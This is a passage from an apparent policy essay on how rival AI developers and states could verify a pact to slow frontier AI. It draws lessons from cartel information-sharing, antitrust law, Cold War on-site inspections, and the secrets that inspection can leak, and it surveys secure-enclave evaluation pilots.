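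The regional pattern also fits their explanation. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published sites served nearly the whole city market. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the sites, and in Northern Jutland, where sites were so far apart that they may hardly have competed already. Still, this is a single episode with only seven quarters of data.

The case is good evidence that visibility can sustain restraint, even among firms that do not want to help each other and even when the information is three months old. It is weaker evidence of how well monitoring would work for AI, because a concrete maker that loses a customer to a secret discount can cut its own price the next day, while a developer that discovers a rival's secret training run may need months to catch up.

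### Cartels that preferred to see less

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members learn about one another. Members of one graphite cartel passed round a calculator and each secretly typed in its sales, so they learned only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and a type of plastic sent their figures to an intermediary, which returned only aggregate statistics.

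Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) argue in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that more information helps firms detect cheating and adjust their prices to the market, but also helps a firm that wants to cheat choose the best moment. In their main model, each firm agrees to stay out of the others' home markets. A firm that can see its rivals' prices and sales can tell when demand in their markets is high and enter then. Without this information, it has to guess when to enter, so cheating is less profitable on average.

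Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, found the same logic in a bidding ring. When its members worried about defection, they hid the planned winning bid from those who had agreed to lose, so a would-be defector couldn't be sure of undercutting it.

A developer that could see every detail of its rivals' work might similarly wait until they were stuck before breaking a pact. But Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result applies to markets where a firm notices at once when a rival enters its home market, and so needs no extra information to catch cheating. AI developers can't count on noticing cheating so quickly, because a secret training run leaves far fewer public traces than a rival's sales do. In examples where firms also need information to detect cheating, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that the best level of transparency is higher when firms are more patient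 and when market demand is less persistent.

This suggests that an AI pact should show rivals whether a developer has kept to the limits, but not how well its research is going. For example, an inspector could report that no training run had exceeded the agreed size, without giving any run's results. The graphite cartel's calculator would be a poor model because it gave only a total, which can't show which developer has cheated.

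### When safety looks like collusion

Monitoring helps companies keep an agreement because each can see what the others are doing, and competition authorities are suspicious of it for the same reason. Danish builders paid more for concrete because its makers could see each other's prices. If AI companies showed each other their training plans and agreed to delay new models, their customers might also pay more or wait longer, whatever the companies' motives.

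Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the risks of such cooperation under American antitrust law. An agreement to pause development may count as a restriction on output. Companies that divide up areas of work risk being accused of dividing the market, and exchanging commercially sensitive plans is a concern in itself. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from working together on safety, even if their fears are unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what coordination the law allows.

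One obvious remedy is to send information through a neutral party. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, note that competition authorities object when firms exchange their individual costs, prices or sales but let them exchange aggregate figures, perhaps through a third party. With few firms, even aggregates reveal too much. Awaya and Krishna cite a Japanese case in which the authority refused to let the two makers of titanium sponge share a total, because each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Frontier AI has only a few more competitors than that, so aggregates could reveal too much there as well.

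Competition authorities also have reason to be wary of intermediaries. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how an intermediary can raise firms' collusive profits by choosing which information about demand or costs to disclose. An auditor of AI developers would be easier to defend if it reported only on safety limits, not on prices, customers or release dates.

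Felstead proposes that Congress create safe harbours (legal protections for specified kinds of cooperation) modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. Regulators could also publish guidance on what they would allow. Guidance would probably be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it, and a company deciding whether to give up its lead may want protection that is harder to remove. A safe harbour has to be narrow. If it covered any agreement that companies described as a safety measure, it could protect an ordinary cartel.

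### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) was an early attempt to design such a pact. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, hold back similar models and restrict access to any already in use. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. They would all resume only once they had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

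Developers would not have to agree to a general slowdown in advance, because a specific finding triggers the pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire the same auditor, or be required by law to pause. The shared auditor would test every participant's models and tell all participants about a failure, so rivals could respond sooner. Alaga and Schuett also think a third party could ease some antitrust concerns. A legal requirement would probably ease them further, since the companies would have no private agreement to defend.

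In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts showed little enthusiasm for having one company scrutinise another, which is a further argument for an outside auditor.

Alaga and Schuett leave the most difficult threshold open, which is how dangerous a test result must be to stop the whole industry. They want it to be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but low enough to catch models that could do severe harm. A developer could also evade the scheme simply by not testing a model. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip tests to release models sooner, and suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, and auditors with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Those auditors would have to check for untested models often enough to find one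 before its developer had gained a lead worth keeping.

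## What Cold War inspections did for trust

For more than 30 years American negotiators asked the Soviet Union to accept on-site inspections, but few treaties included them. Then, between 1986 and 1988, Soviet leaders admitted American seismologists near a nuclear test site, foreign officers at military exercises and resident inspectors at a missile factory. The Cold War ended soon afterwards. Inspection may have helped build the trust that ended it, or relations may have improved first and made inspection acceptable. Which came first matters to AI developers, who would have to accept monitoring while they still distrusted one another.

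### Seismographs near the Soviet test site

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and officials suggested that the Soviets might be secretly conducting small tests. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) describes how Gorbachev's adviser, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, looked for a credible outsider to verify that testing had stopped. The administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part, and an international group of parliamentarians felt unable to monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

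The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 and raised about $1 million in three weeks. By the end of August, American and Soviet seismologists were jointly running three stations about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan (Cochran, 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). The scheme exposed few Soviet secrets because the instruments recorded only ground vibrations, which can reveal an explosion and its approximate size but nothing about how the bomb works.

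The project was more difficult politically. Hardliners in the Politburo strongly opposed it, and Velikhov later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had suggested calling it off and then learned that the Americans had already arrived. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986), however, approved the project on 9 July, the day the scientists set up the first station. It also ordered an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and television coverage of the American scientists, so the party clearly wanted people to see the monitoring.

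In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop American nuclear tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, write that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the House. All three men worked on the exchanges between Soviet and US scientists and have reason to rate them highly. A mass movement against the arms race had also been pressing Congress for years.

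The Reagan administration kept testing. It wanted to develop new types of warhead, so proof that the Soviets had stopped gave it no reason to stop too. Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987. The Senate did not agree to a law that forced an end to American tests until 1992, and a treaty banning all tests followed in 1996. The stations may have strengthened American supporters of a ban, but they did not bring the quick American halt that Gorbachev had hoped for.

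Once Soviet testing resumed, an officer flew to each station before a test to shut down and seal the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. Cochran thought this did little harm, because the project was meant to show that monitors could detect secret tests, and the NRDC now received advance notice of tests that the Soviets had never announced before. Early data from the stations were also consistent with Soviet compliance with a 150-kiloton limit, despite an old American accusation that the Soviets had broken it. American officials had overestimated Soviet explosions because they had not fully allowed for the fact that seismic waves weaken less beneath Kazakhstan than beneath Nevada.

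The Americans were less open in return. The administration told visiting Soviet seismologists that they could not see the proposed station sites in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring technique. If they declined, they could stay only seven days. The seismologists ended up in California, where they chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

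Velikhov later arranged visits to places that worried Washington more. In 1987 he took a group that included three members of the House to a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the US government said violated the treaty limiting missile defences. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, unsuited to directing a missile-defence battle, although its location still broke the treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began to tear the radar down. Another group later visited a site in Kazakhstan where, according to a Pentagon publication, the Soviets were secretly working on laser defences. The group found only low-powered lasers. These visits provide better evidence that openness can correct a specific fear than the seismic stations do, though von Hippel and colleagues don't say whether the Pentagon changed its mind.

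### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side first carried out baseline inspections to check what the other had declared. According to the official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the United States had 60 days from 1 July 1988 to send ten-person teams to 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites. A Soviet colonel cited on the Federation of American Scientists website said that the Americans had carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks.

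Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors at one factory, to watch its gates and patrol its perimeter day and night. The Americans went to a plant at Votkinsk in the Urals that had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked much alike from the outside, as the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains, and American negotiators had insisted on a permanent presence. Soviet inspectors went to Magna in Utah, where a plant had made motors for the American Pershing II missile. The resident inspectors had to make sure that no banned missile left the plant, which they could do without learning how the plant worked.

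American officials expected to recruit up to 400 people and spend more than $120 million a year, including the cost of escorting Soviet inspectors. Secrecy also limited what could be inspected. The two countries agreed to destroy the missiles but not their warheads because, a Reagan administration official told the Senate, checking that the warheads had been destroyed would have been too intrusive.

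American inspectors watched as the Soviet Union eliminated all 1,846 of its missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a process completed by the end of May 1991, according to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website. The State Department's Office of International Information Programs counted 851 American and 540 Soviet or post-Soviet inspections over the 13 years of inspections. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

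The inspections gave each government excellent evidence about the other's missiles. The evidence that the inspections changed beliefs about the other's intentions is mostly anecdotal. George Connell, a Marine colonel and one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, spoke of "the greatest respect" for the Soviet officers he worked with, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports marriages and lasting friendships. People who work together for months may well come to like each other without changing their governments' plans.

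The inspections ended in 2001, and any confidence they created did not last. The United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. It is hard to know whether continued inspections would have saved the treaty, since the resident inspectors had watched only one Russian factory.

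### Exercises and overflights

An army can disguise preparations for a surprise attack as an exercise. To reduce this fear, 35 states signed the Stockholm Document in September 1986, after Gorbachev overruled his generals on inspection. They agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving more than 17,000 troops and to invite one another to observe. A state could also demand an inspection by four of its officers, which the host had no right to refuse. These inspections exposed much less than the INF inspections did, and governments requested few of them. Harahan counts five in 1987, only one of them American. They set a precedent for inspection on Soviet soil, but there were too few to show much about what either alliance came to believe.

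The Vienna Documents, first agreed in 1990, added yearly exchanges of information about armed forces and visits to check that information. Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, members flew unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory. Representatives of the country being overflown travelled on board, and every member could obtain copies of the pictures. States without spy satellites therefore got evidence they could study for themselves and discuss openly with their allies. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

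In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded later that month. Satellites had already revealed the troops, but Ukraine lacked a credible account of Russia's intentions. The Vienna Document gave Ukraine a recognised way to ask for one. Russia's silence was a warning, but the request did not restrain a government that had decided to attack.

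### New START with and without inspectors

Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. Each country declared its forces twice a year and, between declarations, told the other when missiles moved or changed status. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the host country told them how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves.

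The host didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, so even a single check could expose a false declaration. If a country lied about one missile in five at every base, one random check would have a 20 per cent chance of exposing the lie, and ten would have an 89 per cent chance. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) accordingly describes these inspections as valuable for deterring false declarations as well as for providing information.

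In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections because of the pandemic, but over almost three years without inspections they still exchanged thousands of notifications about their weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) gave the official totals that year as 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications. By February 2023 the State Department's total for inspections was still 328, while its total for notifications had risen to 25,449, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law.

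The United States asked to resume inspections in August 2022. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection, and said that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching America. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. His government mainly blamed American hostility, including over Ukraine, but also accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's limits. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld most of its own. The United States also stopped facilitating Russian inspections, according to a U.S. State Department statement (2023).

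The suspension gives an unusual chance to see what the inspectors had contributed. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia did not exceed the limits by a large amount in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) attributes that judgement to satellites and other national technical means. Outside observation was thus enough to rule out a large violation, and inspectors would mainly have helped determine whether there was a small one. An AI pact would need less precise monitoring if it set its limits well below the level that would be dangerous.

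The United States and Russia apparently stayed at or near New START's limits for three years without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists points out that each had planned its new weapons assuming that neither would exceed the limits, which gave both a reason for restraint that didn't depend on inspections. Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. The Federation of American Scientists expects both militaries to plan more for the worst now that they have less information, and calculates that the two arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded every warhead it could.

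In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that there were still no negotiations on limits.

### Did trust come before inspection?

The timing favours the view that politics came first. Seismographs and the idea of inspection had been around for decades. In 1962, talks on an underground test ban failed partly because Kennedy wanted at least five or six on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. The Soviet leadership changed in 1985, and the foreword to *Verification* (1990), a study of Soviet policy by the United Nations institute UNIDIR, describes a "dramatic change" in the Soviet position after that year. Wheeler and colleagues' account of Stockholm, in which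 some trust came first, also supports this view. The reverse later happened under New START, when a wider quarrel ended inspections that had worked well for nine years.

Inspection did not simply follow trust. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year, while the Cold War was still going on. New START, signed long after it ended, allowed the United States and Russia 36 a year between them. Part of the difference is that INF inspectors had to watch thousands of missiles being destroyed. But that doesn't explain the teams that lived beside the missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna, which negotiators wanted because they feared cheating.

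Jane Vaynman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, explains arms control agreements without relying on trust between rivals. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that states are more likely to sign such agreements when political upheaval in a rival country makes them doubt what they believed about that rival. A state that was confident its rival would cheat may now think cooperation is worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". A state that was confident its rival would cooperate may instead "hedge" by replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement and some exchange of information.

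A small example shows why doubt can make inspection attractive. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to a state if its rival complies and −6 if the rival cheats. Inspections cost 0.5, but they catch cheating early enough to limit the total loss to 1. The state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to comply:

| Chance that the rival complies | Value without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
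|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.2 | −0.75 | No agreement |
| 50% | −2 | 0.25 | Agreement with inspections |
| 95% | 1.6 | 1.375 | Agreement without inspections |

Inspection makes an agreement possible for a state that is unsure whether the other side will comply. It doesn't help a state that is nearly sure of being cheated, and a state that is nearly sure of compliance doesn't need it.

The INF negotiations fit this pattern. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and therefore how much verification to demand. Soviet officials had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. In this account, Gorbachev's rise matters because it made American officials less certain of Soviet hostility,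 which falls well short of trust.

Vaynman's theory explains why rivals agree to inspections, but not whether the inspections then improve relations. Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007) examined that question in the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and several United Nations peacekeeping missions. Lindley found that transparency helped in some places and made little difference in others, depending partly on how much the parties already knew. In Namibia and Cambodia, the UN could calm people by correcting rumours. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already watched each other closely, so UN observers had less to tell them.

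The same distinction helps explain the four nuclear and military cases. The visit to the laser site corrected a false belief because outsiders had known so little about it. The Americans learned something from New START inspections that satellites couldn't show them. When Ukraine questioned Russia in 2022, the troops were already in plain view. There is no good evidence in any of the cases that inspection alone made a hostile government trusting. The evidence better supports the conclusion that political change made leaders willing to experiment, and inspection then let them accept limits they would not have accepted on trust alone.

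The Cold War experience is fairly encouraging for AI developers. They wouldn't have to become friends before they let inspectors in, but something would have to make them less sure that their rivals would cheat. A new government, a new chief executive or a frightening accident might do that.

### From missiles to models

The resident inspectors at Votkinsk are probably the most useful precedent. Their presence shows that rivals can accept permanent outside inspectors at a sensitive site if those inspectors have a narrow job. Inspectors at an AI company could have a similarly narrow job, checking only the size of its training runs, but they would need to see more than the Votkinsk team did, because a model can leave a data centre without passing through a gate.

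Reciprocity also applies to AI developers, although it need not mean equal numbers of inspections. The United States inspected many more INF sites than the Soviet Union did because the Soviets had more of them, and both sides accepted this because they had the same rights. The treatment of the Soviet seismologists shows the risk of opening up first without a firm promise of equal access.

Arms control treaties also set detailed procedures for inspections. INF inspectors entered through named airports, carried approved equipment and had escorts throughout. New START had a commission where the parties could discuss disputes. When Russia exempted every site from inspection in 2022, American officials could point out that the rules allowed exemptions only for specific conditions at specific sites. AI inspectors would benefit from equally exact rules about what they may bring, whom they may question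 and when a host may turn them away.

Counting is much harder to transfer to AI. An INF inspector could measure a missile and watch workers cut it up, and under New START every missile had a unique identifying number. A developer can copy a model without leaving a trace a visitor could see, and it can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve customers. Data centres and large stocks of chips are the nearest equivalent to missiles and launchers, so an agreement would be easiest to monitor if it limited those. Even then, inspectors would have to find out how the developer was using the chips, and it took a resident team just to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25, which were physical objects with fixed designs.

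Countries also need months or years to make big changes to their missile forces, so New START's six-monthly declarations stayed useful. At METR's latest rate, AI models' time horizons would more than triple in six months. The Soviet Union took almost three years to destroy its INF missiles, and a limit on AI capabilities could become obsolete in much less time.

The INF Treaty and New START each began as an agreement between two governments, which had only one relationship to manage. Six frontier developers would have 15 relationships among them, and some of the developers would answer to rival states. Russia and the United States already face a simpler version of this problem. The United States now wants China included in any new nuclear agreement, and China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

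That refusal also shows how much the Cold War agreements depended on rough parity. When two arsenals are about the same size, an equal limit looks fair. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both ended with none of the types it banned. AI developers who stopped at the same moment would remain at different levels, and even if the leader agreed to wait for the others, it would still have the knowledge that put it ahead.

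## The secrets that inspection gives away

A frontier developer's lead depends largely on what its researchers know, so inspectors who confirm that it has slowed down may also learn how to catch up with it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it explains the rarity of arms control better than fear of cheating does. A state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it refuses because they would also see things that could help a rival defeat it.

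### Two conditions for a deal

Coe and Vaynman use a model in which B might secretly build a new weapon and A wants to prevent it. The two sides share a benefit worth 1 a month. Each values next month's benefit at *d* times this month's, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − *d*). In any month B can spend *k* on secret work, which produces the weapon with probability *p*. If the work fails, A detects the attempt with probability *t*. Admitting inspectors raises *t*, but it may also help A in an arms race or a war.

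Under the transparency requirement, B must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains:

*d*[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *dpG* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding a race or a war, and *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. B loses the benefits of the deal if A detects the work or if the weapon appears, so a higher *t* makes cheating less attractive.

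Under the security requirement, the deal must be worth at least as much as the two sides could get by abandoning it:

*E* + *pN* + (1 − *p*)*C* − *k*/*d* ≤ 1/(1 − *d*)

*E* is what A would get by racing or attacking using everything its inspectors had learned. The other terms on the left are what B would get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. *N* is B's position with the new weapon, and *C* is B's position if there is no deal and the work has failed. More intrusive inspections raise *E*, and if the left side exceeds the right, no division of the benefits will satisfy both sides.

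Suppose *d* is 0.95, so the two sides have 20 to share. A race would leave A with 10 and B with 9, but B would have 14 if it got the weapon. Secret work costs 0.2 a month and has a one-in-ten chance of success. The formulas then imply that A needs at least a 21 per cent chance of detecting the work each month, and that the deal fails if inspection gives A secrets worth more than about 0.7.

| Monitoring | Monthly chance of detection | Value to A of the secrets | Result |
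|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 0 | B cheats |
| Limited inspections | 30% | 0.3 | The deal holds |
| Unlimited inspections | 90% | 2 | A exploits the secrets |

If the limited inspections revealed secrets worth 0.8, none of these arrangements would support a deal.

If inspection leaked no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could open up until A was almost certain to notice any cheating. In the model, B can also have an innocent reason to refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that when there is no deal, B stays closed only to protect its position in a conflict. It has no reason to hide its arming, since A already expects B to arm.

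The trade-off is milder when there are few other secrets near what inspectors have to check. Inspectors would need to visit only a small number of large plants to check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs. Checking a ban on turning that material into bombs might require visits to military bases all over the country, because the work is quick and looks much like testing ordinary explosives.

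### Battleships, bombers and missiles

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any under construction. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a country could call up trained civilians or switch an aircraft factory to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials thought the system worked.

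Britain would not accept similar supervision itself. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers feared that France would discover how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. American officials did not want Japan to learn about American defences in the Philippines. The conferences produced no limits on land or air forces. Britain feared revealing its weakness, and an AI company that had exaggerated its progress to investors might fear inspectors for the same reason.

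The CIA observed in a 1951 report on disarmament that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces, but in 1972 they limited them in the SALT I agreement, which had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreement. The rockets had also changed. In the early 1960s the Soviets launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, but by 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart.

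In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The United States eventually concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and manufacturing methods. Its later proposal limited intrusive access to one production plant and added a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly because it would expose bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

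These records are good evidence that officials worried about the trade-off before they knew how the talks would end, but weaker evidence that the trade-off decided the outcome. The missiles barely changed between the two rounds of INF talks, but the Soviet leadership did. Coe and Vaynman also judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials thought of it, and a government that doesn't want an agreement can always complain that inspections are too risky. They calculate that the arms races they studied, including one involving Iraq, account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That shows how important these cases were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

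### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why some technologies are harder to limit than others. Daley (2026) applies their two measures to AI in *Proving the Negative*. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector may come across.

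| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: states agreed limits and had several ways to check them | Warships: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: states accepted intrusive inspections of civilian plants | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: states agreed almost no limits |

Nuclear inspection works despite the similarity between civilian and military fuel because an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons could not be separated from other space systems in this way. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that it could not verify a comprehensive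 ban, and that inspections would reveal too much about other American space systems.

AI software resembles the anti-satellite case. The same model can help a bank or a weapons laboratory, and switching it between them may take only new instructions. Companies, governments and armed forces also use AI for so many purposes that an inspector examining it closely could learn about almost any of them. States could ban harmful uses instead of limiting capabilities, but they might then discover each other's violations only after the damage was done.

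The chips are more promising. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, but a single cluster may serve researchers, customers, spies and soldiers. An agreement to pace development could limit the size of training runs for both military and civilian AI. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from other computing, but they wouldn't need to know what the finished model was for. That makes detection easier, but the building would still contain unrelated secrets.

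### What an inspector could take away

To check the size of a training run, an inspector might ask for its code and settings, which could reveal the developer's algorithms. Records of the data could show which sources and practice tasks had improved the model. Notes on failed experiments would show a rival what not to try. An inspector who learned how the developer guarded its computers could help someone break into them. And if a developer claimed that its chips were busy serving customers, the simplest proof might be the customers' requests, which may contain medical, legal or commercial secrets.

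Even a narrow report can reveal more than its recipients need. Daley points out that a series of bare compliance statements might disclose how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine these statements with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and publications to estimate when the next model would be ready. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

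An inspection that reveals a training algorithm does more harm than one that reveals a warhead count. A country that learns how many warheads its rival has must still build its own, and the count soon goes out of date. But a developer that learns a better training method can use it on every chip it owns. The method may also be short enough for an inspector to memorise, unlike the model weights (the numbers that training produces), which fill very large files.

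The loss is also permanent. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can recover its earlier position by expelling the inspectors, but a developer can't make a rival forget an algorithm. Some advances are harder to take away than simple ideas, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods designed around particular hardware, so an agreement would be safer if inspectors saw those instead. Some advocates of opening whole laboratories to inspection reply that the secrets leak anyway. If so, inspection would reveal less that a rival couldn't learn by other means.

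### Narrowing the view

One response is managed access, in which the host lets inspectors answer an agreed question but restricts where they go and what they see. States have used such restrictions for decades. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, limited the time and place of inspections. The method is well established for tanks and missile factories, but no comparable agreement has tested it on AI training. An AI company could show inspectors its power records and chip inventories but keep its code hidden. Inspectors would still have to choose the sites and records themselves.

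An information barrier goes further by putting a device between the inspector and the secret. The sensor for the INF Treaty was one, since it revealed only whether a missile was banned. The equivalent for AI might read a company's training logs and report only whether any run had exceeded the limit. Both sides would have to trust the device. The host might suspect it of recording too much, and the inspectors might suspect the host of feeding it false logs.

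A neutral organisation can play the same part, seeing everything but reporting only whether the host has complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would avoid the trade-off in principle. In practice, one side may doubt that the organisation is impartial, and the other may fear that its rival's spies will join the inspection team, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed area called a secure enclave, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip then issues an attestation, a cryptographic certificate that identifies the program it ran. A developer can put a secret model into the enclave and an evaluator can add secret test questions, without either seeing what the other supplied.

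OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, tried the idea with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* calls this a small-scale pilot. Anthropic provided an open-source model in place of its own, and the team used enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to test it against a biology dataset the institute hosted. The pilot showed that the parts could work together, but it did not involve a valuable model that needed protection.

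In a later trial, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluator AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute used unreleased prompts to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. This is progress for testing finished models, but a rival cannot learn from it whether the developer has a better model elsewhere or how fast it is training the next one.

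Protecting a whole training run is a much bigger task, because the run may occupy thousands of chips for months in a building the developer controls. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, sets out ways to protect weights and users' data, but only while a finished model is answering requests. Governments are still at the research stage. NIST's *Announcement* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to study private evaluations with OpenMined, and the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* requests information from companies and specialists in confidential computing and verification.

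Daley wants any monitoring system to have "filterability", meaning that the compliance result can be separated from everything else and the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but thinks it is still unknown whether a full monitoring system could resist a hostile state.

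A developer that restricts its data because it fears spying also makes its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival may then ask for more access, which makes the developer more afraid. Better analysis might find cheating in less data, but it would also find more secrets. Daley adds that technical evidence can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. For example, the annual inspection quotas that Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over were political judgements rather than seismological findings. Joint tests could at least establish what a monitoring system detects and what it leaks before negotiators commit themselves. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

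### Publishing the research

If developers had no secret algorithms, inspectors could not steal them. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, builds on this idea. It recommends, rather than predicts, a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to slow AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that the plan would also spread power among more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that its first principle was to buy time and its second was "total research transparency", which would stop AI projects from hoarding secrets for competitive reasons.

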